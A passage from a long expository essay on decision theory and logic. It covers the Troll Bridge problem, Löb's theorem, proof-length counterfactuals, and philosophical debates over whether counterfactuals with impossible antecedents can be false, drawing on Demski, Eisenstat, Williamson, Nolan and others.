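Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter points out that this isn't valid in general, since a conclusion that depends on an assumption may not be provable without it. The order of steps above avoids the problem, because "if the agent crosses" is already part of S.

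Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it would be more sensible to be unsure. The agent also reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. Demski doesn't blame it for refusing to cross, because it acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe without proving that its logic is consistent, which it can't do.

### The comparison with the smoking lesion

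Demski compares Troll Bridge to the *smoking lesion*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In this story, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people more likely to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking seems to have no reason to quit. But because smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, evidential decision theory apparently recommends that this person quit.

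In Troll Bridge, inconsistency in the agent's logic plays the role of the lesion. It would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. In both problems, the agent avoids an action because of what it would reveal, even though avoiding it wouldn't remove a lesion or make the logic consistent. Demski attributes the resemblance to the way proof-based and evidential agents both treat an action like an observation, adding it to what they know and working out what else must be true.

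Demski, who has never been satisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up, calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply to the original that smokers can notice their own urge to smoke. Once they know about the urge, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion. The agent at the bridge has no such symptom to check, because a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency.

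The two cases also differ in where the evidence comes from. The link between smoking and cancer comes from statistics about other people and would hold whatever this smoker decided, while crossing is linked to inconsistency only because of how the agent itself responds to proofs.

### When a loss of 0.000001 is enough

In Demski's second version, the agent weighs risks but still doesn't cross, even though PA is very probably consistent. This agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of not crossing is 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The first two clauses are a chicken rule for probabilities, and they keep the agent from dividing by zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because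 its probability of crossing was 0.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. Either crossing had the higher expected payoff or its probability was 0. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Its probability of crossing must therefore have been 0.
3. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

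The agent is then certain that crossing is worth −10, so it stays without weighing the risk. Suppose it instead gave probability q to the troll blowing up the bridge if it crossed. Crossing would be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, so it should cross if q is less than 1/2. If the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, it should cross unless q were above about 0.9999999. But the proof would still work, since −0.000001 is also less than 0. Demski regards the refusal to cross as an outright mistake.

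This agent knows every consequence of its axioms, which no real agent does. Demski says the argument only requires that the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objects that "provable" could then mean two things. If it means provable in PA, the agent may cross because it hasn't found the proof yet, and the argument fails at step 2. If it means provable by the agent's own limited search, there are only finitely many such proofs, and the usual Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replies that, given some further assumptions, a limited prover can still prove a version of the theorem about itself, and cites Critch's work on limited searches.

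This reply works for the proof-based agent. Suppose the agent searches proofs of up to k characters, one of them shows that it gets −10 if it crosses, and it crosses anyway. It must also have found a proof that it gets more if it crosses, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent's run is finite, so PA also proves that it does cross. PA is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Critch's theorem, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is provable for every k above some threshold.

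Critch's proof assumes that checking a proof inside the proof system takes little more space than the proof itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this with a weaker, provable assumption that the check's length is at most polynomial in the proof's length. An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences it has neither proved nor disproved requires a separate argument, because it can cross without having proved anything.

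### A troll that punishes exploration

The natural remedy is exploration, in which the agent crosses now and then to see what happens, but this is also a "dumb reason" to cross. Demski argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. The probabilistic agent takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. A slightly more cautious agent would take any action with probability below some small number e, since it has little experience of actions it almost never takes. Exploring at rate e does much the same thing using an outside source of randomness.

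So Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The agent faces the bridge repeatedly. With probability e it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and otherwise it behaves much like the previous agent. Suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10 in a certain round, but it crosses anyway. It knows that staying is better, so either it is exploring or its chicken rule made it cross. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing yields −10.

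This refusal is expensive. If the agent crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would average

10(1 − e) − 10(e/2) = 10 − 15e

which is 9.85 when e is 1%. If it refuses, it still crosses in half of its exploration rounds and averages −5e, or −0.05.

The same thing happens to an agent that uses logical induction, the market method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops. Demski's post omits the argument for this case, but an earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, sketches one that its author hadn't checked in detail. If a proof that crossing is bad is available to the market, its prices eventually reflect that proof. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and the troll makes those crossings bad, as the proof concluded.

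That post describes an agent that chooses its policy early, using a market that has run for only a short time, and lets the policy decide how to use later information. This solves several other problems, but it only delays the agent's discovery of the proof. The early market also has to run longer as the problems get larger, or the agent would never improve, so the agent eventually finds the proof before it commits to crossing.

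*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) examines how market prices come to reflect a proof. A safe crossing has utility 1, staying has utility 0.5 and an explosion has utility 0. If prices jump to 1 as soon as a sentence is proved, the agent probably refuses to cross. Standard logical induction has a loophole with a similar effect. Once a sentence has a proof, traders can't lose by buying it, so the budget rules let them buy as much as they like. One trader can then outbid everyone who has been betting that crossing is good. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore stop the agent from crossing, which is the step needed to apply Löb's theorem.

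The post closes the loophole by limiting how many shares each trader can move and adding a wealthy trader, the "enforcer", which starts buying whenever the price of "crossing pays 1" falls below 51 cents. Traders who want to stop the agent have to sell at that price, and they lose 49 cents a share whenever the agent crosses without exploring. They should run out of money before the enforcer does, so the agent keeps crossing. This depends on a result about gamblers that the post doesn't prove, and it assumes that proofs about past crossings don't arrive with a bias towards explosions. The modified market technically isn't a logical inductor, though it keeps all the properties that the original paper proved. The author calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects a proper solution not to need exploration. The design still shows that refusal depends on how an agent responds to proofs, so an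 agent can learn about logic without being forced to refuse.

Whether an agent that learns only from rewards keeps crossing depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts out thinking that crossing is good, it crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing. If it starts out thinking that crossing is bad, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll's response confirms its belief each time. Demski considers this an unfortunate result of the agent's initial beliefs. In the Troll Bridge problem itself, agents that reason about logic refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

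### Whether shorter proofs mark genuine consequences

Eisenstat originally used this kind of case to attack a conjecture about proof length. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Garrabrant had suggested that ψ would genuinely follow from φ if "if φ, then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ, then not ψ". The idea fits the plain 5-and-10 problem. "If A takes the 10, it gets 10" follows from a few lines of code, while proving that A would get 0 requires first showing that A takes the 5.

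Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. Nobody has a definition of a genuine counterfactual consequence, so people have to judge examples by intuition. For now, "much shorter" could mean half as long. Garrabrant also didn't name a proof system, because a conditional might have no proof in PA but a very short one in a stronger system, and that short proof might be why people find the conditional convincing. The workshop participants failed to find a counterexample so many times that they named the conjecture the "Trolljecture".

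Eisenstat's *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses the case described earlier, in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it pays 10, but PA proves that it pays 0. The conjecture also requires checking for a proof of the opposite. There isn't one, because PA can't rule out that it is inconsistent, in which case the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since only the bad conditional, that action 1 pays 0, has a proof, it counts as genuine under the conjecture.

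If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, both conditionals have proofs. The bad conditional has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA also proves that action 1 yields 10, by tracing the agent's computation and showing that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n characters, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. We can make the difference in length between the two proofs as large as we like by increasing n.

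The bad conditional is wrong even for someone who reasons in PA and doesn't know that PA is consistent, a case Eisenstat considered. Such a person should be unsure what action 1 would yield, but PA proves that it would yield 0. Eisenstat locates the fault in a step that reasons from the agent taking action 1 back to the proof search that would have made it do so. The step is logically valid, but it infers a cause from its effect. In a causal diagram, we work out what an action would do by cutting the arrows that lead into it and following only the arrows that lead out. Eisenstat's example shows that we need a similar method for logic, and nobody has a good one.

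*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture. Take the axioms of PA, add "PA is consistent", and then add "the agent takes action 1". Together these are contradictory, but it takes a fairly long proof to show it. If d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from these axioms, the post scores φ as

d(not φ) / (d(φ) + d(not φ))

The score is close to 1 when φ is much easier to prove than its negation. Proving from the new axioms that action 1 pays 10 takes only a few steps, while proving that it pays 0 requires Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the two proofs took 100 and 9,900 characters, and refuting each payoff took about as long as proving the other, a payoff of 10 would score 0.99, which matches intuition. But a commenter points out a weakness in this method. Mathematicians add useful theorems to the set they start from, and if Gödel's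 theorem were already in that set, the contradiction would be much easier to reach.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version that adds the stronger axiom that PA is sound. In it, X is a statement that is unrelated to the agent and hard to prove or refute. Action a pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b pays 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a pays 10. No such proof exists, so it takes b. If we add the axiom that the agent takes a, then it must have found such a proof, and since PA is sound, a pays 10. This argument is very short, and it reaches the same conclusion even when X is false.

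One commenter first accepted the conclusion, then noticed that it relies on the same inference from an action to what produced it. They still preferred the proof-length approach to the alternatives because some reasoning of this kind seems necessary. For example, an agent facing its twin should conclude that if it cooperates, the twin's program must cooperate too.

*Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers instead of the 0/0 that conditional probability gives. But in Eisenstat's second example, proof length already gives a definite answer, and that answer is wrong when X is false.

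### Whether refusing is reasonable

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the proof sounds reasonable in plain English. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that its logic is consistent. Since only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, the agent concludes that the bridge would blow up and that it should not cross.

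Demski accepts the translation but compares it to a bad way of playing chess. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, so if you did it, you would be a poor player and would bungle the checkmate. You then reject a winning move because making it would suggest that you play badly.

The commenter replies that a player whose skill varies from day to day might be right to worry about a move that tempts weak players. Demski concedes that you can fairly expect poor play to follow a move if you already have a reason to think the move is a sign of poor play. But that expectation can't be your only reason for thinking the move poor.

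This distinction separates the two versions of Troll Bridge. The proof-based agent can't prove that the bridge is safe and never takes a chance. Its refusal to cross is defensible because crossing would mean something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent does take chances, so before it finds the proof, it has no reason to think that only a fault could make it cross. When it turns down a gain of 10 to avoid any risk of losing 0.000001, its reasoning is circular in the way Demski describes.

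Another objection is that the result depends on the agent's default action. The proof-based agent stays if it can't prove anything useful, so if it crosses, it must have proved something. If it crossed by default, crossing would show nothing about its logic, and the argument would fail. Demski answers that we would need to know the right default for every problem in advance. We can also change the troll so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. Demski expects the proof to work again but hadn't checked it in detail. The agent would no longer seem to control the consistency of arithmetic, though it would still reject crossing because of a circular argument. But this change weakens the complaint that the agent reasons badly, since a program that crossed by default really would be blown up. The probabilistic version is more convincing because the default matters only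 in a tie.

### Counting only what the action causes

Another commenter distinguishes predicting the agent from being the agent. If we know the agent's code and see it step onto the bridge, we should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But when deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Crossing doesn't make PA inconsistent, though an inconsistency in PA would, if anything, cause the agent to cross.

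This reply gives the right answer at the bridge, and Eisenstat at first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for it. But it is hard to say what causes what among mathematical facts. One proposal in the discussion is to give logic a causal order and have the agent accept only proofs that don't run backwards from an action to its causes. Nobody in the discussion worked out such an order, which would have to let the agent's action affect the output of its twin's program but not the consistency of PA.

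In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes how Eisenstat's approach avoids the need for an objective order. It treats counterfactual beliefs as subjective, much as probabilities are, and requires only that they be consistent with one another. The main rule is that if the agent believes B would lead to C, and B happens, then C must happen too. The agent may therefore keep expecting 10 from crossing, even after proving that crossing yields −10, until it crosses and finds out. Such a proof no longer keeps the agent from crossing, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

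Demski thinks this rule allows too much. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10 dollars, an agent that takes one box and gets 10 can keep believing that it would have got 11 by taking both. It learns only about the action it took, so it may never correct this belief. Demski also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, somebody can offer it a set of bets that it is certain to lose money on overall. According to Demski, Eisenstat came to accept this argument.

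### An agent that would ignore the proof

Demski proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10. To apply Löb's theorem, we assume that PA proves that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation then falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses for a good reason, and the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. We therefore can't show that a proof of "crossing yields −10" would make that statement true. The argument fails, no such proof turns up, and both expectations stay at 10.

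A commenter finds it worrying that this agent would ignore conclusive evidence, and suggests that the troll could treat this as a dumb reason too. Demski accepts the first point as a necessary drawback of the solution. Any agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross, and this agent never finds the proof that it is prepared to ignore. Its confidence can come from having crossed many such bridges safely. On the second point, if the troll blew up the bridge under anyone who departed from evidential reasoning, nobody could cross, since evidential reasoners don't cross either.

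So far this only describes what a solution should do. Demski hadn't constructed an agent that learns such expectations, and said it was an open question which rules would make the two kinds agree after enough experience without forcing them to agree inside the proof.

The same commenter suggests a simpler remedy, in which the agent stops thinking when it sees that more thought might be harmful, or returns to its earlier beliefs. Demski replies that the agent would need a rule for when to stop. The troublesome proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. If it instead returns to its earlier beliefs, it either repeats the same reasoning or has to remember why it went back, and that memory may be enough to reconstruct the proof.

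### Whether the problem is too hard

Demski also considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept that agents will sometimes reason like this. Demski doesn't see trolls that read an agent's logic as a major practical concern, but the problem is a simple test for theories that would be hard to check in realistic cases.

A fair test must leave the agent some way to succeed. Suppose a troll blew up the bridge whenever PA proved that crossing was bad for that agent. A commenter shows that by Löb's theorem, every agent would then either refuse to cross or be blown up, however it assigned its values. An agent that refused to cross that bridge would be right. A troll could also punish agents that learn from rewards unless they had already crossed safely, which none of them could do.

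The original Troll Bridge is different. PA is consistent, so a program that always crosses gets 10. An exploring agent that crosses whenever it isn't exploring averages 9.85. The troll also isn't punishing the agent for a fault it has, since the condition for blowing up the bridge is false for the program and rarely true for the exploring agent. The agent loses the money because it believes an argument that would fail if the agent didn't believe it.

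All of Demski's versions use some form of the chicken rule, so we might drop it. Demski thinks that would be a severe conclusion, because the rule blocks spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. An agent without the rule would need another way to reject these proofs, and Demski suggests that finding one may require a full account of what would follow if a logically impossible statement were true.

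## Whether a conditional about the impossible can be false

The material conditional doesn't help an agent work out what it would get by taking the 10, because it is true whenever its first half is false. The agent needs a *counterfactual*, a conditional of the form "if X were so, Y would be so". Philosophers' standard account of when counterfactuals are true works well for actions that someone could have taken. But it makes every counterpossible (a counterfactual whose first half is impossible) true, and philosophers disagree about whether to accept that result.

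### The closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) explained counterfactuals in terms of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. "If X were so, Y would be so" is true if Y holds in the worlds closest to ours where X holds. A world is close if it resembles ours in the relevant respects, which usually means it differs only as much as X requires. Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties.

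*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "if it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late". To check it, we consider worlds much like ours but without the snow. If a signal also failed last night, the train is late in those worlds too, and the conditional is false. The material conditional would still be true, simply because it did snow.

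Counterfactuals also can't be chained the way material conditionals can. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) repeats a classic example. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a Communist, and if he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because in the closest worlds where Hoover is a Communist, he is still an American. Więckowski explains such cases without possible worlds, using rules of proof that treat an assumption differently depending on whether it is factual or counterfactual.

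If X is impossible, no possible world contains X. There is then no closest X-world in which Y fails, so the conditional is true whatever Y is. "Every unicorn is gentle" is true for the same reason if there are no unicorns. Stalnaker got the same result by adding an "absurd world" where every sentence is true and using it for impossible suppositions.

"Impossible" here means that something could not have been so, which is different from being certain that it isn't so. Timothy Williamson illustrates this in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished". We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless, so the sentence isn't a counterpossible, and it is false.

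An agent that is merely certain it won't do something therefore has less of a problem than a program like A. A traveller who is sure of taking the train could still have taken the bus, so "If I took the bus, I would be late" has an ordinary truth value, even though the conditional probability is 0/0. But what A outputs is a mathematical fact, and on the usual view mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. If A outputs 5, there is no possible world where it outputs 10.

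### The case for making them all true

Williamson argues that vacuism follows from much weaker assumptions than Lewis and Stalnaker make. Suppose that the truth of "if X were so, Y would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make X true and which make Y true. Suppose too that Y matters only in worlds where X holds, since the conditional is about what would happen if X were so. If X is impossible, there are no such worlds, so Y makes no difference, and all conditionals that begin "if X were so" have the same truth value. One of them is "if X were so, X would be so", which is surely true, so they are all true.

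Lewis mentioned a variant in which all counterpossibles are false, but it would make "if X were so, X would be so" false for every impossible X. He also argued separately that every sentence follows logically from a contradictory supposition, and that whatever follows logically from a supposition would, it seems, be so if the supposition were. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, by Kocurek and Jerzak, quotes his remark that someone faced with such a supposition might just shrug and answer that anything at all would then be true.

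Vacuism also lets us swap two names for the same thing in a conditional without changing whether it is true. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would also have hit Phosphorus. But a non-vacuist wants to accept "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" and reject "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", which differs only in one name for Venus. Williamson finds it implausible that "if" should become sensitive to names just because the supposition is impossible. He gives a similar example with "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same plant. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" sounds trivially true, but a non-vacuist will usually call it false if the last "gorse" is replaced with "furze".

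In the twin prisoner's dilemma, A's output and its twin's output are the same mathematical fact. If we may swap equals within a conditional, "if A cooperated, A would cooperate" implies "if A cooperated, its twin would cooperate". A non-vacuist who rejects swapping as a general rule needs another reason to accept the second conditional.

Williamson considers proofs by contradiction the best examples of useful reasoning from the impossible. For example, we can show that there is no largest prime by supposing that n is the largest and considering n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

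1. Every prime would divide n!, so no prime would divide n! + 1. If n were the largest prime, n! + 1 would be prime.
2. But n! + 1 is larger than n. If n were the largest prime, n! + 1 would not be prime.
3. So if n were the largest prime, n! + 1 would be both prime and not prime. That is absurd, so there is no largest prime.

This explanation works only if the first two conditionals are both true, although they contradict each other about n! + 1. Vacuism makes them both true. If a non-vacuist allows impossible worlds where arithmetic breaks down, the steps of the proof might fail in those worlds.

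### Why people might reject true conditionals

Vacuists still have to explain why so many counterpossibles sound false. In Daniel Nolan's example of Hobbes squaring the circle, nobody is tempted to say that sick children far away would have cared. Williamson thinks that we judge a conditional by supposing its first half and asking whether the second half seems right. On his account, this leads us in practice to reject "if X, then not Y" whenever we accept "if X, then Y", and vice versa. This rule never goes wrong when X is possible, but it leads us to reject something true when X is impossible.

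There is an argument for "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too", although it sounds false because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. Since 288 is divisible by 3, if 289 were as well, their difference, 1, would be too. Adding 1 to 289 would then give another multiple of 3. Williamson says that we miss arguments like this because they are longer and less obvious. When an impossible supposition leads to both Y and not-Y, we accept whichever we reach first and reject the other.

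On this account, people resemble Benson-Tilsen's agent, which keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action. We think "if A took the 10, it would get 10" is true and "if A took the 10, it would get 0" is false because the correct payoff comes to mind first. This explains well why people handle the 5-and-10 problem without trouble, but it would also make our success partly luck, since an agent that reached the other payoff first would be reasoning no worse.

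*Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) notes that if our judgments of conditionals come from a rule of thumb, as Williamson proposes, its mistakes will feel as intuitive as its successes, so a theory built to fit every intuition will fit the mistakes too. The paper also asks whether Williamson can combine this rule with his claim that necessity can be defined using counterfactuals, so that X is necessary if a contradiction would be true were X false. Anyone who judges conditionals by their second halves will reject every conditional that ends in a contradiction, and so will never recognise a necessary truth this way. Williamson agrees that people have to override the rule, and says that mathematicians do so whenever they give a proof by contradiction.

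He also objects to the common complaint that vacuism makes counterpossibles uninformative. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem. A step in a proof has to be something we already know, and nobody could know this conditional without first proving the theorem. So a conditional can be true even when we aren't entitled to rely on it.

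This defence is reasonable for people, but it doesn't work for the agent that takes the 5. That agent has proved "if I take the 10, I get 0", so by any ordinary standard it is entitled to rely on it. If the agent's belief is neither false nor unjustified, a vacuist has to explain the mistake another way, perhaps as using a conditional for a purpose it can't serve.

### Worlds where the impossible happens

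*Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997) starts from arguments between people who can't both be right. Some set theorists accept the axiom of choice and others reject it. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side believes something that could not have been true. Yet each side can work out what would follow if the other were right, and neither thinks that everything would follow. The same is true of disputes about logic and metaphysics. Another example is the question of whether P = NP, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Researchers work out the consequences of both answers, though one answer is impossible and nobody knows which.

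Nolan doesn't think proofs by contradiction support non-vacuism. A proof that went from its assumptions to "the moon is made of green cheese" and back would be bad even if every step were valid, because readers couldn't see that the steps were valid. We therefore don't need false counterpossibles to explain what is wrong with it.

Nolan makes some counterpossibles false by adding *impossible worlds*, which represent ways things could not have been. The rule for counterfactuals stays the same, except that the closest worlds may be impossible. On a common version of this view, an impossible world is the set of sentences true there, and the set needn't obey any logic. It can contain "Hobbes squared the circle" without containing "sick children cared". If such a world is among the closest where Hobbes succeeds, "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children would have cared" is false.

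Nolan's *Strangeness of Impossibility Condition* limits the damage this could do to ordinary reasoning. It requires every possible world to be closer to ours than any impossible one, so when X is possible, the closest X-worlds are all possible and the usual logic of counterfactuals still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) expresses the idea by saying that reality would turn upside down before logic or mathematics failed. Kocurek and Jerzak point out that vacuism is a special case of this framework, in which impossible worlds are never close enough to count.

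Berto and colleagues defend a theory of this kind against Williamson. Lewis's argument assumed that if something would be true under a supposition, whatever follows logically from it would be true too. Berto and colleagues accept this only when the supposition is possible. Without that restriction, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining, which is the sort of conclusion they want to avoid. Classical logic still holds in every possible world, so they can reason about worlds where it fails without giving it up.

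Philosophers who think these conditionals can be false also accept that swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a conditional is true. For example, if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken, but if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, the mistake would be in modern logic. Williamson's rocket argument still works because the rocket could have stayed on course, so only possible worlds matter. He would reply that this makes "if" behave in two very different ways, although people notice no change when they move from possible suppositions to impossible ones.

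### What to hold fixed

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about which facts still hold under a supposition. In another of Nolan's examples, someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you say 11. Surely you would not have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13, but Williamson argues that you would. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps like this, 0 would be 1. Since you gave 0 right answers, you would have given 1.

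Berto and colleagues answer that this argument relies on more facts than the obvious one. We can conclude that you would have been wrong from just your answer and the fact that 11 isn't 13, but to conclude that you would have been right, we also have to keep the rules for how sums change when we take 1 away. Supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 already means supposing that addition works differently, so we have little reason to keep those rules. In a proof about primes, however, everyone keeps the ordinary facts about multiplication, so both conditionals about n! + 1 are true in that context.

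Williamson objects that a critic could reject almost any valid argument by claiming that the context had changed. He also finds it very hard to hear the prime argument as unsound in any context, whereas ordinary changes of context are easy to notice. It is fair to ask for some independent evidence of such a change. But counterfactuals about possible things depend on context too. Williamson's own example is whether Julius Caesar would have used catapults or nuclear weapons if he had commanded in the Korean War.

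The same distinction applies to the 5-and-10 problem. "If A took the 10, it would get 10" follows from the code of U alone. Deriving "If A took the 10, it would get 0" also requires the fact that A takes the 5, which we give up when we suppose that A took the 10. A non-vacuist can therefore keep U's code and drop A's actual output, so that only the correct conditional remains true. Eisenstat gave the same diagnosis of the bad conditionals in his examples, where the reasoning ran backwards from the action to what produced it.

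Williamson's theory of mistaken intuitions faces a further problem. Berto and colleagues consider the supposition that it is both raining and not raining. "It would be raining" and "it would not be raining" both seem true, although the rule of thumb should make us reject one of them. "It would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday" both seem false, although under the rule we should reject one only after accepting the other. Williamson already uses pairs like the one about rain to show that even non-vacuists must allow exceptions to the rule. The Tuesday pair is harder for him to explain, though he could say that we have no reason to accept either sentence and mistake that for thinking both false.

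Berto and colleagues also call the rule ad hoc, since they see no evidence for it beyond the intuitions it is meant to explain away. That goes too far, because Williamson cites psychological experiments in which people treated two conditionals as inconsistent when they had the same first half and opposite second halves. But the experiments show only that people reason this way, and a non-vacuist can agree while holding that the rule gives the right answer in the Hobbes example.

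### Two conditionals about computers

Intuitions about Hobbes and Tuesdays may not settle much. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for evidence in a branch of mathematics, the study of which problems a computer could solve if it could solve others. It includes these three:

- The *validity problem* is to decide whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid.
- The *halting problem* is to decide whether a computer given a certain input will ever stop.
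- The problem of *arithmetical truth* is to decide whether a given sentence about the whole numbers is true.

No algorithm solves any of them, as results by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s imply. Jenny argues that this isn't just a limit of our machines or of physics. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if one doesn't exist, it could not have existed. Now compare two sentences:

- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could solve the halting problem.
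- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth.

According to Jenny, the first is true and the second is false. Mathematicians prove results like these by imagining a computer with an *oracle*, a storage device that holds the right answer to every question about one problem. A computer with an oracle for the validity problem can use the oracle's answers to settle questions about halting, but not questions about arithmetical truth. The proof-based agents use an oracle for the halting problem.

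Vacuism makes both sentences true, and the variant in which all counterpossibles are false makes both false, so neither view distinguishes them. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to claim that an established science has nothing to study. Under vacuism, solving any one unsolvable problem would mean being able to solve all the others, and the science would only separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

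A vacuist can reply that the mathematics never supposes anything impossible. An oracle is a set of answers that exists even though no algorithm can produce it, so the "if" in textbooks would be a loose way of talking about oracles. Jenny answers that the definition using oracles is meant to capture an informal, counterfactual idea, just as Turing's machines capture the informal idea of an algorithm. Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, agrees that scientific practice could be a decisive reason to give up vacuism, but critically examines various examples that philosophers have offered.

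Whoever is right about the word "if", the theory of oracles has a precise rule for telling good conditionals from bad ones, and decision theory does not. The rule works because an oracle connects to the computer at a known place and leaves everything else unchanged. Replacing A in U with another program works the same way, but only once someone has specified where A and its copies are.

### When the words change their meaning

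Kocurek and Jerzak take a middle position, which they developed for suppositions that contradict logic itself. The Liar sentence is "This sentence is not true." It seems false that the moon would be made of green cheese if the Liar sentence were both true and not true. But if we also suppose that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings, the conditional becomes hard to deny, because given those meanings, everything follows from a contradiction.

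Kocurek and Jerzak conclude that a conditional about the impossible can be false only if the supposition changes the meaning of some word in it. We usually describe imaginary situations in our own language. If people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for different planets, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, because we are using the names in our own way. But we can also let a supposition change how we use a word. If we suppose that "not" means what it means in some other logic, our supposition is coherent, and we can work out what follows from it. Without such a change, Kocurek and Jerzak agree with the vacuists that the conditional is true.

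Kocurek and Jerzak's approach may not cover every counterpossible. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" seems false even when all its words are used normally, because hydrogen peroxide is poisonous. Kocurek and Jerzak nevertheless suggest that their approach extends to such cases.

Applied to A, the approach would let the name "A" stand for a different program that outputs 10, which is a possible situation. If the twin is also described as running A, changing what "A" means changes the twin too, so both cooperate. If the twin's code is written out in full, the twin stays the same, and A again considers payoffs it can't get. The answer would then depend on how the problem is worded. We could avoid this by deciding which words should change together, but that requires knowing which programs depend on A's choice.

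### What an impossible action scores

Several versions of causal decision theory use counterfactuals directly. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the simplest to Stalnaker and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. If V(o) is the value of outcome o, the score of an action a is the sum over all outcomes of

P(if a, then o) × V(o)

Suppose the possible prizes are 0, 5 and 10, and an agent is certain that action a is impossible. If every counterpossible is true, the agent should be certain that a would yield 0, that it would yield 5, and that it would yield 10. The action then scores 0 + 5 + 10 = 15, which beats a sure prize of 10 even though no prize is worth more than 10.

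Subtracting 10 from every prize should not change which action is better, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two rooms is warmer. But the impossible action now scores −10 − 5 + 0 = −15, which is less than the sure prize, now worth 0. The probabilities in the formula normally add up to 1, so the subtraction lowers every score by 10. For the impossible action they add up to 3, so its score falls by 30, while the sure prize falls by only 10. Subtracting any amount greater than 2.5 reverses the ranking.

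If every counterpossible is false, the probabilities add up to 0, and the impossible action scores 0 on any scale. But this doesn't settle the choice either, because the value of the sure prize still changes with the scale.

| Which conditionals about the impossible action are true | Prizes 0, 5 and 10, against a sure 10 | Prizes −10, −5 and 0, against a sure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 15, wins | −15, loses |
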